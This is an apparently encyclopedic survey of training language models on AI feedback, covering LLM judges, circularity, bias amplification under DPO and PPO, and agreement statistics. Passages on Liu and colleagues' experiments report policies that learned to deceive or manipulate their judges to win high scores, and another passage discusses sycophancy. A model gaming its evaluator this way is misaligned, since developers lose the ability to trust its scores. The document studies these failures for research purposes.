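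The experiments used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and started from several open models. Some models learned only by imitating example answers to all the prompts. Others imitated answers to 10% of the prompts and then learned from AI preference labels on the remaining 90%, using DPO. The example answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and the labels from GPT-4 or Claude.

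For models trained on GPT-3.5's examples, adding preference training on a stronger model's labels raised the win rate by more than ten points in most cases. But models trained only to imitate the stronger model's answers did as well or better. When the stronger model supplied both the examples and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. This was despite an evaluation that favoured preference training, since the same LLM used the same prompt to label the pairs and judge the results.

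Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation that applies when the policy is weak. Preference training can only reinforce answers that appear in the pairs. In their toy problem with 100 possible answers, a student tended to choose answers around the 40th percentile of quality and a teacher around the 80th. Training on labeled pairs of its own choices improved the student, but copying the teacher worked better because the student's pairs contained too few good answers.

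That can't be the whole explanation, because in the main experiments one answer in every pair came from the model that wrote the examples. When that model was GPT-4, the pairs did contain good answers. Presumably GPT-4's answer usually won, so the labels would mostly have trained the policy to write like GPT-4, as the examples had already done.

The paper's abstract attributes the gains from AI feedback "virtually entirely" to the weaker source of examples, but its later discussion is more cautious, allowing that AI feedback could work well with accurate labels and a good range of answers. It also doesn't extend the criticism to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognise a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one, so their preferences can teach a model things that their own examples leave out. For an LLM, writing an answer can even be cheaper than comparing two, because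 it has to read both to compare them.

### Gains without a stronger model

Defenders can point to experiments in which the labeller was no larger than the model being trained. Lee and colleagues repeated their summarisation test with PaLM 2 XS as the judge, the same size as the policy. People still preferred the trained model to the starting model 68% of the time, or 59% after correcting for length. For helpful replies, they used the starting policy itself as the judge, so a stronger labeller can't explain the gain. The judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and people preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

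Constitutional AI also supports training on AI labels. Its judge came from Anthropic's own series of models, and crowdworkers found the policy less harmful after reinforcement learning than when it had only been trained to imitate the rewritten answers. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a model improved at answering medical questions by marking its own answers against experts' criteria, but the paper covers only one medical benchmark.

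These results show that AI feedback can do more than pass on a stronger model's abilities. They don't refute the practical advice, because none of them compares AI feedback with imitating a much better model. A small developer with access to such a model, and permission to train on its answers, should probably start by imitating it. A company training the most capable model available has no better model to imitate, so the objection is much weaker in its case.

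### Practice by 2026

Open models are now commonly trained on AI-scored pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 as examples, and updates UltraFeedback by choosing more carefully which answers to label. Thirty open models answer each prompt, and a small reward model predicts the quality of every answer and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The system picks two answers that probably differ a lot in quality, and an LLM judge scores both on UltraFeedback's four criteria. The reward model then learns from the new labels before the next batch.

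The team chose a judge after comparing several judges, prompts and scoring methods, then tested the finished datasets by training models on them. With their best selection method for DPO, the average score on four benchmarks rose by 12.7 points, compared with 3.7 for the original UltraFeedback pairs. An LLM judge scores one of the four, AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, the gains are 8.3 and 4.0 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on that judge. As few as 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs did better than 60,000 random ones. The method saves labels rather than computing, because the system still has to generate 30 answers to every prompt.

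One rival method, which used no judge, paired an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model and always labelled the large model's answer as better. With DPO, this gained 13.7 points, slightly more than the careful selection. The result fits Sharma and colleagues' suspicion that much of the useful information lies in which model wrote an answer. But the same pairs produced a poor reward model, worse than one trained on randomly chosen pairs with a judge's labels, and they did much less well with two other training algorithms. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have used this kind of pairing.

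Judges have also moved from labelling pairs to scoring answers during training, often against a rubric (a list of criteria for a particular prompt). Lambert describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an LLM writes the rubric from a reference answer and sorts the criteria into essential, important, optional and common pitfalls. For the question about the blue sky, an essential criterion might be mentioning the scattering of sunlight, and a pitfall might be claiming that the sky reflects the sea.

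Scoring this way can be very cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for a run of 50 training steps. But experts had written an average of more than seven criteria for each of 402 prompts, so some of the human work had moved from labelling answers to specifying in advance what a good answer needs. Larger judges need more computing power. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used four machines to train a policy and another four to run a judge that reasoned before scoring.

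Among large developers, DeepSeek has described one of the most complete replacements of human labels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) relies on rules for tasks that a program can check, such as code with tests. For other tasks, the policy itself judges answers against rubrics, replacing a conventional reward model that needed extensive human labelling. Reinforcement learning trains the model to judge and to write at the same time. DeepSeek applies this method to specialist models and then trains the final model to imitate them, so the judge's preferences reach users indirectly. The company reports better performance with only a "minimal set" of human annotations, but its account of the method gives neither the number of annotations nor a comparison with training on human labels.

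Google DeepMind has applied the idea beyond text. In *SIMA 2* (2025), a Gemini-based model scores an agent's attempts at tasks in virtual worlds, and the agent trains on the scored attempts. Two developers' reports can't establish what the whole industry does, and human labels are still used. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, describe human or AI feedback as still the main approach where answers can't be checked directly. Their experiments also give a reason for caution about DeepSeek's claim that reasoning judges are highly robust. Policies trained with such judges also earned high scores from a stronger judge, but they did so by learning to deceive both judges.

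## The case that AI feedback is circular

Critics call AI feedback circular because the judge's approval is both the goal of the training and the evidence that the training worked. For example, GPT-4 scored the answers in the UltraFeedback dataset and later judged the chatbot that Cui and colleagues had trained partly on those scores. If the chatbot has a high win rate in such a test, it may have become better, or it may have learned to write what GPT-4 likes.

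The argument has four premises:

1. The judge makes systematic errors, so it favours answers with some feature more than people do.
2. The policy can write more answers with that feature.
3. Training magnifies the error, so a slight lean in the judge becomes a strong habit in the policy.
4. The final test doesn't reveal the problem, because a similar judge runs it.

If all four are true, a developer can make a model worse while its scores improve. If only the fourth is false, the model still has the bias, but the developer finds out.

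*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes the stronger claim that using one language model to judge another's output is circular by construction, and that improving the judge cannot help. A judge's verdicts can't establish that the judge is reliable, but that doesn't mean training on them will fail. Lee and colleagues trained one policy with its own starting model as the judge, and people preferred the result. The four-premise version of the argument is more useful because experiments can test each premise.

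### Three kinds of circle

Sometimes the model being trained is also the judge. DeepSeek-V4's policy, for example, scores its own answers against rubrics. If such a model has learned a false claim, it may repeat the claim in an answer and then mark the answer correct, and training would then reinforce the mistake.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title term for a judge's bias towards models trained on data that the judge or a related model wrote. They found this bias in most of the model pairs they tested. Two different models count as related if one learned from the other's outputs or started as a copy of it, or if both belong to the same family, such as GPT. Related models may agree because of their shared training, so *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating their agreement as independent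 confirmation.

AI feedback can be circular when the same judge both trains and evaluates a model, even if the judge is unrelated to the policy. AlpacaFarm trained a LLaMA policy on noisy labels from simulated judges built on OpenAI models. The policy gained ten points when the same judges scored it, but crowdworkers saw no improvement.

### How training magnifies a small bias

The third premise follows from the standard training objective. Suppose the judge's reward equals the human reward r plus a bonus b for every answer with some feature. Let f(y) be 1 if answer y has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal trained policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

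π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) · e^(b·f(y)/β)

Without the last factor, this is the policy that training on the human reward would produce. The last factor is e^(b/β) for every answer with the feature and 1 for every other answer. Adding up the probabilities of the answers in each group and dividing one total by the other gives

odds of the feature with the judge's reward = e^(b/β) × odds with the human reward

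PPO and DPO have the same ideal solution under the Bradley–Terry model, as Xia and colleagues note, so the result applies to both.

The question about the blue sky again has two equally good answers, one bulleted and one plain. People choose each half the time, but the judge chooses the bulleted one 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, σ(b) = 0.6, so b = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Suppose the reference policy uses bullets in 20% of its answers, for odds of 0.25. Training on the human reward would leave the share at 20%, because people are indifferent.

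With β = 1, the judge's slight bias towards bullets multiplies the odds that the policy uses them by 1.5, from 0.25 to 0.375, and the share of responses with bullets rises from 20% to about 27%. With β = 0.1, the same bias multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which raises them to 14.4 and the share to about 94%.

Repeated training can have a similar effect even when the penalty is strong. Some developers train in rounds and use the policy from each round as the reference for the next. At β = 1, each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, so over five rounds the share rises from 20% to 27%, 36%, 46%, 56% and 65%. One round at β = 0.2 would have the same effect. If every round used the original reference, the penalty would hold the share at 27% regardless of the number of rounds.

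| Training | Answers with bullets (%) |
|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 20 |
| Human reward | 20 |
| Judge's reward, β = 1 | 27 |
| Judge's reward, β = 1, five rounds with a new reference each time | 65 |
| Judge's reward, β = 0.1 | 94 |

The assumed lean of 60% is smaller than one measured in an LLM judge. In *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo compared 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one used a list, and it favoured the list about 76% of the time. Even a lean of 53% would, at β = 0.1, raise the share of bulleted answers from 20% to about 45%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a shift from 50% to 53% as an example when deriving the same multiplier for human raters whose judgement changes under stress.

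The bias also reduces quality. With a bonus of 0.405, a bulleted answer can score 0.405 lower than a plain one on the human reward and still tie with it on the judge's reward. People would choose the plain answer 60% of the time.

Random errors don't introduce a bias toward bullets. If an unbiased judge gets a quarter of its labels wrong at random, it still chooses each of two equally good answers half the time, so b is zero and the share of bullets stays at 20%. The errors shrink the gaps in reward between better and worse answers, for instance from 2.2 to 0.85, but a developer can compensate by collecting more labels and lowering β. With a biased judge, lowering β makes the bias worse because it increases e^(b/β).

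### What the calculation assumes

The formula describes a policy that has reached the ideal solution, which real training rarely does. Dubois and colleagues set β to 0.02 for PPO on human labels. At that value, the formula implies that a 60% preference for bullets would multiply the odds of bullets by more than 600 million. But their PPO runs did best after only 40 to 80 steps, when the policy had moved only part of the way to the ideal solution. The formula is therefore better at predicting the direction of the change than its size. GRPO makes the size even harder to predict because it rescales the scores within each group of answers.

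The calculation also assumes that the bonus is the same for every answer with the feature. A real judge may raise an answer's score for five bullets and lower it for fifty, so the policy should settle somewhere in between. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that an uneven bonus can change the direction of the effect. With a strong penalty, a feature becomes more common if answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. As the penalty weakens, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

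They tested the mechanism on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the third premise, but also shows that stronger optimisation reduces a fault when the reward model scores the faulty answers lower.

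The second premise, that the policy can write more of what the judge overvalues, also has limits. Training with a divergence penalty changes the probabilities of answers the reference policy can already give, and *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that it does not add answers to which the reference gives zero probability. At β = 0.1, the bias in the example would raise a feature's frequency from one answer in a thousand to about one in twenty, but a feature found in one answer in a million would remain very rare.

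Experiments confirm that the starting policy affects which of a judge's flaws get exploited. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained starting policies to write several kinds of flawed answer that were otherwise too rare to study. They predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the judge accepted each kind of flawed answer by how often the starting policy wrote it. This prediction was correct in all 12 main runs where a policy came to exploit its judge, while the judge's error rate alone identified the first flaw in only six. A judge can therefore have a serious flaw that a particular policy never exploits, at least in a short run.

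Longer runs are less reassuring. Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, usually without a divergence penalty. With judges that scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from a stronger judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and neither did a divergence penalty. With reasoning judges, the policies' scores from the stronger judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies took that long to learn an effective strategy.

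### When people share the bias

The bonus b measures how far the judge departs from people, so a preference that both share doesn't count towards it. Suppose people choose the bulleted answer 55% of the time and the judge chooses it 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, training on human labels would raise the share of bulleted answers from 20% to 65%, and training on the judge's labels would raise it to 94%, so most of the increase would have happened with human raters. Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to prefer lists and bold text, though usually less strongly than GPT-4.

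A model that uses more bullets has improved if people really find them easier to read. But if people like bullets at first glance and learn less from them, human labels have the same fault as the judge's labels, and comparing the judge with human raters won't show it.

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to raters who reward agreement. They regard this as support for supervision based on explicit rules or on models, which might avoid the raters' bias. This is almost the opposite of what critics of AI feedback conclude. Whether such supervision avoids the bias depends on the judge, since a model trained on human preferences may also have learned to reward agreement.

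The arithmetic applies to any rater with a consistent bias. The case against AI feedback in particular depends on two practical differences. First, a group of human raters has many individual biases, some of which cancel out, while a single LLM judge applies the same biases to every pair. This is a difference of degree, because human raters who share an employer and working conditions may also share biases. Second, an LLM judge is cheap enough to use for the final test as well, so developers may never pay people to check the result.

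### Why the final test can miss it

The clearest measurement of the fourth premise comes from search engines. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz, Zendel and colleagues evaluated 60 search systems with UMBRELA, an open-source tool that uses an LLM to grade how relevant a text is to a query. On the original results, UMBRELA's grades and human grades favored different systems in only 8% of pairs. When the team reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades, that figure rose to 18%. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human grades.

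Yet human assessors also found that the reordering had improved the search results. UMBRELA was useful as part of the system, but its scores greatly exaggerated how good the results were, so it was a poor way to test them. The experiment changed no model's weights, so it resembles best-of-n sampling more than PPO or DPO. It also shows that a judge's good agreement with people may not last once a system has adapted to that judge. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) predicts that this will happen without any cheating, as developers build LLM judgements into their systems for good reasons.

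Using an unrelated judge sometimes fixes the circularity. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating written reports, held up in a test for circularity when it tied its judgements to source documents and used a judge from a different model family.

But different judges can share a weakness. One policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a reasoning judge won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy won by writing text that manipulated the judge instead of doing the task. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, although the training judge had learned from labels produced by another OpenAI model. The researchers discovered the manipulation by reading the answers.

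### Which disputes test which premises

The main disputes about AI feedback bear on different premises of the argument:

| Disputed question | Premise it tests |
|---|---|
| Does high agreement with human raters show that a judge is reliable? | The judge makes systematic errors |
| Do judges favour their own outputs and those of related models? | The judge makes systematic errors, and a similar judge misses them |
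| Do biases towards length and formatting reach the trained model? | The policy can write more of what the judge favours, and training magnifies the error |
| Can a judge pass on traits that its labels do not show? | The final test doesn't reveal the problem |
| Does a model that judges itself drift further each round? | Training magnifies the error |
| Can a small set of human labels correct the judge? | The judge's systematic errors remain in the training signal |

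## What agreement with human raters shows

Developers usually justify replacing human raters with an LLM judge by citing an agreement rate. They argue that the judge can take a person's place if it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. In Dubois and colleagues' study, for example, simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a crowdworker. Such figures show that a judge's choices resemble human ones, but working out how often the judge is right takes further assumptions. The figures also don't show which pairs the judge gets wrong, and that matters most for a model trained on its labels.

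### Agreement beyond chance

With two possible labels, a coin toss already agrees with anyone half the time, so a raw agreement rate looks better than it is. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters get from chance towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When both labels are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5, so 65% agreement gives a kappa of (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.30. The crowdworkers' 66% agreement gives 0.32.

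Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two raters check answers for harmful content and each flags 10% of them. They would agree by chance on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. That is lower than the kappa for AlpacaFarm's judges, whose agreement rate was only 65%.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. For two raters and two labels, it is almost identical to kappa. It also works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with ordered scales, where a gap of one point can count for less than a gap of four.

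Both coefficients define chance as labelling without looking at the answers, but a crude rule can do much better than that. On AlpacaFarm's labels, always choosing the longer answer gives 62.2% agreement, which is a kappa of 0.24. Length alone could therefore account for most of the pool's kappa of 0.30, and neither coefficient distinguishes a judge that assesses content from one that counts words.

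### Estimating accuracy from agreement

To get from agreement to accuracy, suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, that all pairs are equally hard, and that each crowdworker independently picks the better answer with probability p. The majority of three is then right with probability

m = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A fourth crowdworker agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

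p·m + (1 − p)(1 − m)

If p is 0.74, then m is 0.83 and the agreement is 66%, which matches the figure for AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers. Replacing p with the judge's accuracy, q, and keeping m at 0.83 gives the judge's 65% agreement when q is 0.73. On these assumptions, each human picks the better answer about 74% of the time and the judge about 73%.

Under the same assumptions, even a perfect judge would match the majority on only 83% of pairs, because the majority is wrong on the rest. The human baseline also has to be measured against a majority, as the judge is. Two individual crowdworkers would agree with each other on 62% of pairs, and a judge no more accurate than they are would score four points higher just from being compared with a majority.

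The mismatch can be much larger. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.715 with the average of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158 on average. Averaging 16 ratings removes most of the individual noise, whereas the correlation between two experts is lowered by the noise in both their ratings. If the experts' ratings share a single common signal, one expert should correlate at roughly 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The judge still does better than that, but by less than in the published comparison.

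Noise inflates AlpacaFarm's measure of bias. Under the assumptions above, two separate groups of four crowdworkers would have different majorities on 28% of pairs even with no bias, so the 38% measured for the pool overstates its bias.

However, AlpacaFarm's data suggest that the judges' errors are not independent. The pool's variance of 0.26 means that one of its labels matched the majority of three others 74% of the time. If errors were independent, each label would have to be right 80% of the time to produce that rate. Labels that accurate should also match the human majority on 70% of pairs, but these matched it on only 65%. The simulated annotators evidently share some mistakes, or at least some preferences that the crowdworkers don't have.

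The assumption that all pairs are equally difficult is also doubtful. Suppose instead that 32% of pairs are obvious and the rest are toss-ups. People would again match the majority on 66% of pairs (all of the obvious ones and half of the others), and a judge with 65% agreement would be right on about 97% of the obvious pairs. The same published percentage could therefore come from a judge that errs on a quarter of all pairs or from one that almost never errs when there is a clear answer. Individual votes help distinguish these cases, since three crowdworkers would be unanimous on 42% of pairs if all were equally difficult, and on 49% if 32% were obvious and the rest toss-ups.

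### When people and judges make the same mistakes

The agreement formula gives the same result for p = 0.26 as for p = 0.74, because raters who are usually wrong agree as often as raters who are usually right. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs the worse answer looks better, perhaps because it is worded more confidently, and crowdworkers pick the better answer in those pairs only 26% of the time. They still agree with each other 66% of the time, but their overall accuracy falls from 74% to 64%.

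A judge misled by the same answers keeps its 65% agreement with people, and its accuracy also drops to about 64%. A judge that isn't misled by them stays at 73% accuracy, but its agreement with people falls to 59%. A developer who chose between the two by agreement would therefore pick the less accurate judge.

Benchmarks with carefully checked labels show that surface appeal can badly mislead a judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar, which has an adversarial part where the worse answer is made to look better. On the adversarial pairs, the judges agreed with the human labels 46% of the time on average, which is below chance, while their median agreement on the easy part was 89%. Always choosing the shorter answer scored 80% on the adversarial pairs. Across eight benchmarks, the judges' average agreement ranged from 46% to 82%, so an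 agreement figure applies only to the kind of pair it was measured on.

The judges often contained more information than their verdicts reflected. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, and it matched the human labels on 85% of the adversarial pairs. It still matched them on 69% after the influence of length and other surface features was removed.

### Published figures, old and new

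The best-known agreement figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 expert votes on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of pairs of answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

These percentages exclude ties. With ties as a third label, the experts agreed with each other only about 63% of the time, as *MindTailor* (2026) notes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the team recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted, so the ties included inconsistent verdicts as well as close calls. In a separate test with very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Excluding ties therefore removes many of the pairs on which the judge is least reliable, but a developer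 who needs a label for every pair has to keep them.

In Zheng and colleagues' data, agreement between LLM judges and human raters rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better. In preference training, both answers often come from the same policy, so figures near the lower end are more relevant.

Studies of newer judges often report similar parity with people, on quite different tasks. In *PRBench* (2025), LLM judges and experts checked answers to professional questions against a list of criteria. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had people and an LLM judge decide whether responses violated a rubric. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people and an LLM judge compared research ideas and could declare a tie.

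| Study | Judge | Measure | Judge with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | GPT-4.1 | Kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| *PRBench* | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kappa | 0.535 | 0.589 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | The study's main judge | Raw agreement | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw agreement, with ties | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Claude Opus 4.8 | Raw agreement, with ties | 65.0% | 44.0% |

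The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and labels differ. It is easier to agree on whether a stated criterion is met than on how two research ideas compare, and adding a third label lowers raw agreement.

Noise in human votes can explain why the judges in the last two rows agree with people more often than people agree with each other, even if the judges don't understand people any better. When two people's votes are compared, both contain noise, while a consistent judge adds little of its own. If two people were each right 74% of the time, they would agree with each other on 62% of pairs, but each would agree with a perfect judge on 74%. Ties also account for much of the gap, since people directly contradicted each other on only 10% of comparisons, about as often as they contradicted the judges. The figure for agreement between people is also uncertain, with an interval from 30% to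 58%.

In the same study, the two judges agreed with each other on 82% of comparisons, far more often than either agreed with people. A developer who checked one judge against the other would have greatly overestimated how well each agreed with people.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these measures says how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three human raters and roughly 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

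1. Set one rater aside.
2. On each item, see whether the LLM's label or that rater's label matches more of the remaining raters. If they match equally many, both get credit.
3. Test whether the LLM's share of credits is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of LLM labels.
4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

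Suppose an LLM does better than an expert on 15 items out of 100, the expert does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the LLM scores 80% and the expert 85%. Calderon and colleagues set an allowance, ε, of 0.2 for experts. The LLM wins under that allowance because its five-point deficit is significantly smaller than 20 points. With the 0.1 they use for crowdworkers, the LLM loses because the same deficit is not significantly smaller than 10 points. An LLM can therefore "beat" a rater in this test when it is slightly worse but much cheaper.

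They tried six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one LLM passed the test with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of MT-Bench items but beat none of the three experts. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because each expert had labelled only about 82 of the items and the test is hard to pass when human raters disagree a lot.

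The original test also requires the same raters to label every item, which is rare in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The LLM passes if the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%, even after allowing for sampling error.

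With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 18 recent LLMs passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 47%. The dataset mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set about persuasion. On MultiPref, a dataset of preference pairs, agreement among the human raters had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while replacing one with either of two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24.

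One dataset had independently established correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing the test meant being accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works for recognising objects in photographs, a task with clear answers. It can't settle whether the test works for preferences, and the team acknowledges that the test cannot detect errors the LLM shares with people.

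The newer test becomes too easy to pass when people disagree, which is the opposite of the original test's weakness. Its margin grows with human disagreement, so in simulations even a random labeller began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a lower alpha.

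### Equal agreement, different tastes

Two judges that each agree with people on 65% of pairs can agree with each other on anywhere from 30% of pairs, if their errors never overlap, to 100%, if they make the same errors.

Comparisons of whole systems hide such differences even more. AlpacaFarm's rank correlation was 0.98, even though the pool's agreement on individual pairs was 65%. Random errors shrink the gaps between systems without reordering them, and a judge's preference for lists may not change the order either if all the systems use lists about equally often. But training on that judge's labels rewards an answer with a list over one without.

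In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) measured how features of the answers affected the verdicts of people and four open-weight judges on the same pairs. Their main dataset, SciArena, contains 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, with votes from 102 researchers. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with the other features held fixed. The table gives the change in that chance, in percentage points, when an answer's lead in a feature grows by one standard deviation.

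| Feature | Humans | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Greater length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| More unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Three of the judges clearly favoured longer answers, but people did not. Skywork, the only one trained specifically as a judge, was neutral about length but penalised extra citations almost four times as heavily as people did. Neither the length bias nor the citation bias would show up in an accuracy score. Someone choosing a judge to avoid length bias would pick Skywork and might end up with a model that cites too little.

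In a smaller dataset of 169 comparisons, by contrast, people strongly preferred longer answers, so human preferences depend on who votes and on what. They also penalised answers by about 10 points when the citations didn't match the reference list, and the judges did not show the same strong effect. The judges did react when Hou and colleagues tampered with the references, but more to wrong past years than to impossible future ones. People could open the cited sources and the judges couldn't, which may explain part of the difference between them. The estimates are correlations, so they don't prove that any of these features caused a verdict.

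### What a majority vote discards

Most of these measures treat the majority's answer as right and the other votes as mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with discrete labels, the ideal judge in their test always gives the majority's label. That is reasonable when raters barely disagree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967, so treating the majority as right would discard almost no real disagreement, and human noise could not explain a judge's departure from their scores.

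Preferences are often divided. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one. Single votes from random people preserve that split on average. Taking the majority of three votes turns it into 65 to 35, the majority of 25 turns it into 85 to 15, and a judge that always predicts the majority turns it into 100 to 0. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores is 0.4 with single votes, 0.6 with the majority of three, and 1.7 with the majority of 25, and it grows without limit with the judge's labels. A policy trained on the judge's labels would be trained as if everyone preferred the short answer.

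Some of the raters in the minority may also belong to the same demographic group. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed Omar and colleagues' test against the whole pool of raters. When the team repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed among Latinx raters.

Disagreement between LLM judges may help find pairs that people also disagree on. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven people compare the answers in 23 pairs, 21 of which had divided LLM judges. The people also split on some of these, and their agreement ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the pair. The sample is too small and too carefully selected to show how common this is.

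A judge could instead try to reproduce each person's choices. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected 4,200 judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". An LLM given no information about the annotator matched that person's choice 45% of the time on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, compared with 33% for random guessing. The best setup overall used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight of the annotator's earlier choices and the person's spoken explanations of them, and reached 58% on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness.

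Part of that gain depended on whose examples were used. On average, an annotator's own examples worked better than someone else's by about three points on harmlessness and four on helpfulness. But averaged over all setups, the simulations did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicted the person's most common choice. On the roughly one-fifth of items where an annotator disagreed with the consensus, the simulations predicted the annotator's label 36–37% of the time. Random guessing would get a third of those items right, while a judge that always followed the consensus would get none. The study has no estimate of the highest accuracy a simulation could reach, because He and colleagues didn't ask the annotators to judge the same pairs twice.

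Neutral votes, which made up 44% of choices on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness, were part of the difficulty. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, those who often voted neutral on one tended to do so on the other. The sample is small, but this suggests that a neutral vote partly reflects the annotator's standards and not just how close the two responses are. A standard preference pair can't record a neutral vote, so a developer has to drop it or force a choice. Either way, the training data show a clearer preference than the annotator had.

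## Do judges favour their own outputs and those of related models?

An agreement rate averages over answers from many authors, so it can hide a judge's favouritism towards one of them, such as the judge itself. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because the judge's outputs may in fact be better. GPT-4's answers, for example, are usually better than those of a small open model, so GPT-4 should usually prefer them.

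Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran the best-known early test, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare their own summaries with those of other models and of people. The judges tended to prefer their own summaries and, in a separate task, did better than chance at identifying them. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to change how well it identified its own text, its self-preference changed roughly in proportion. This suggested that judges favour their own text partly because they recognise it.

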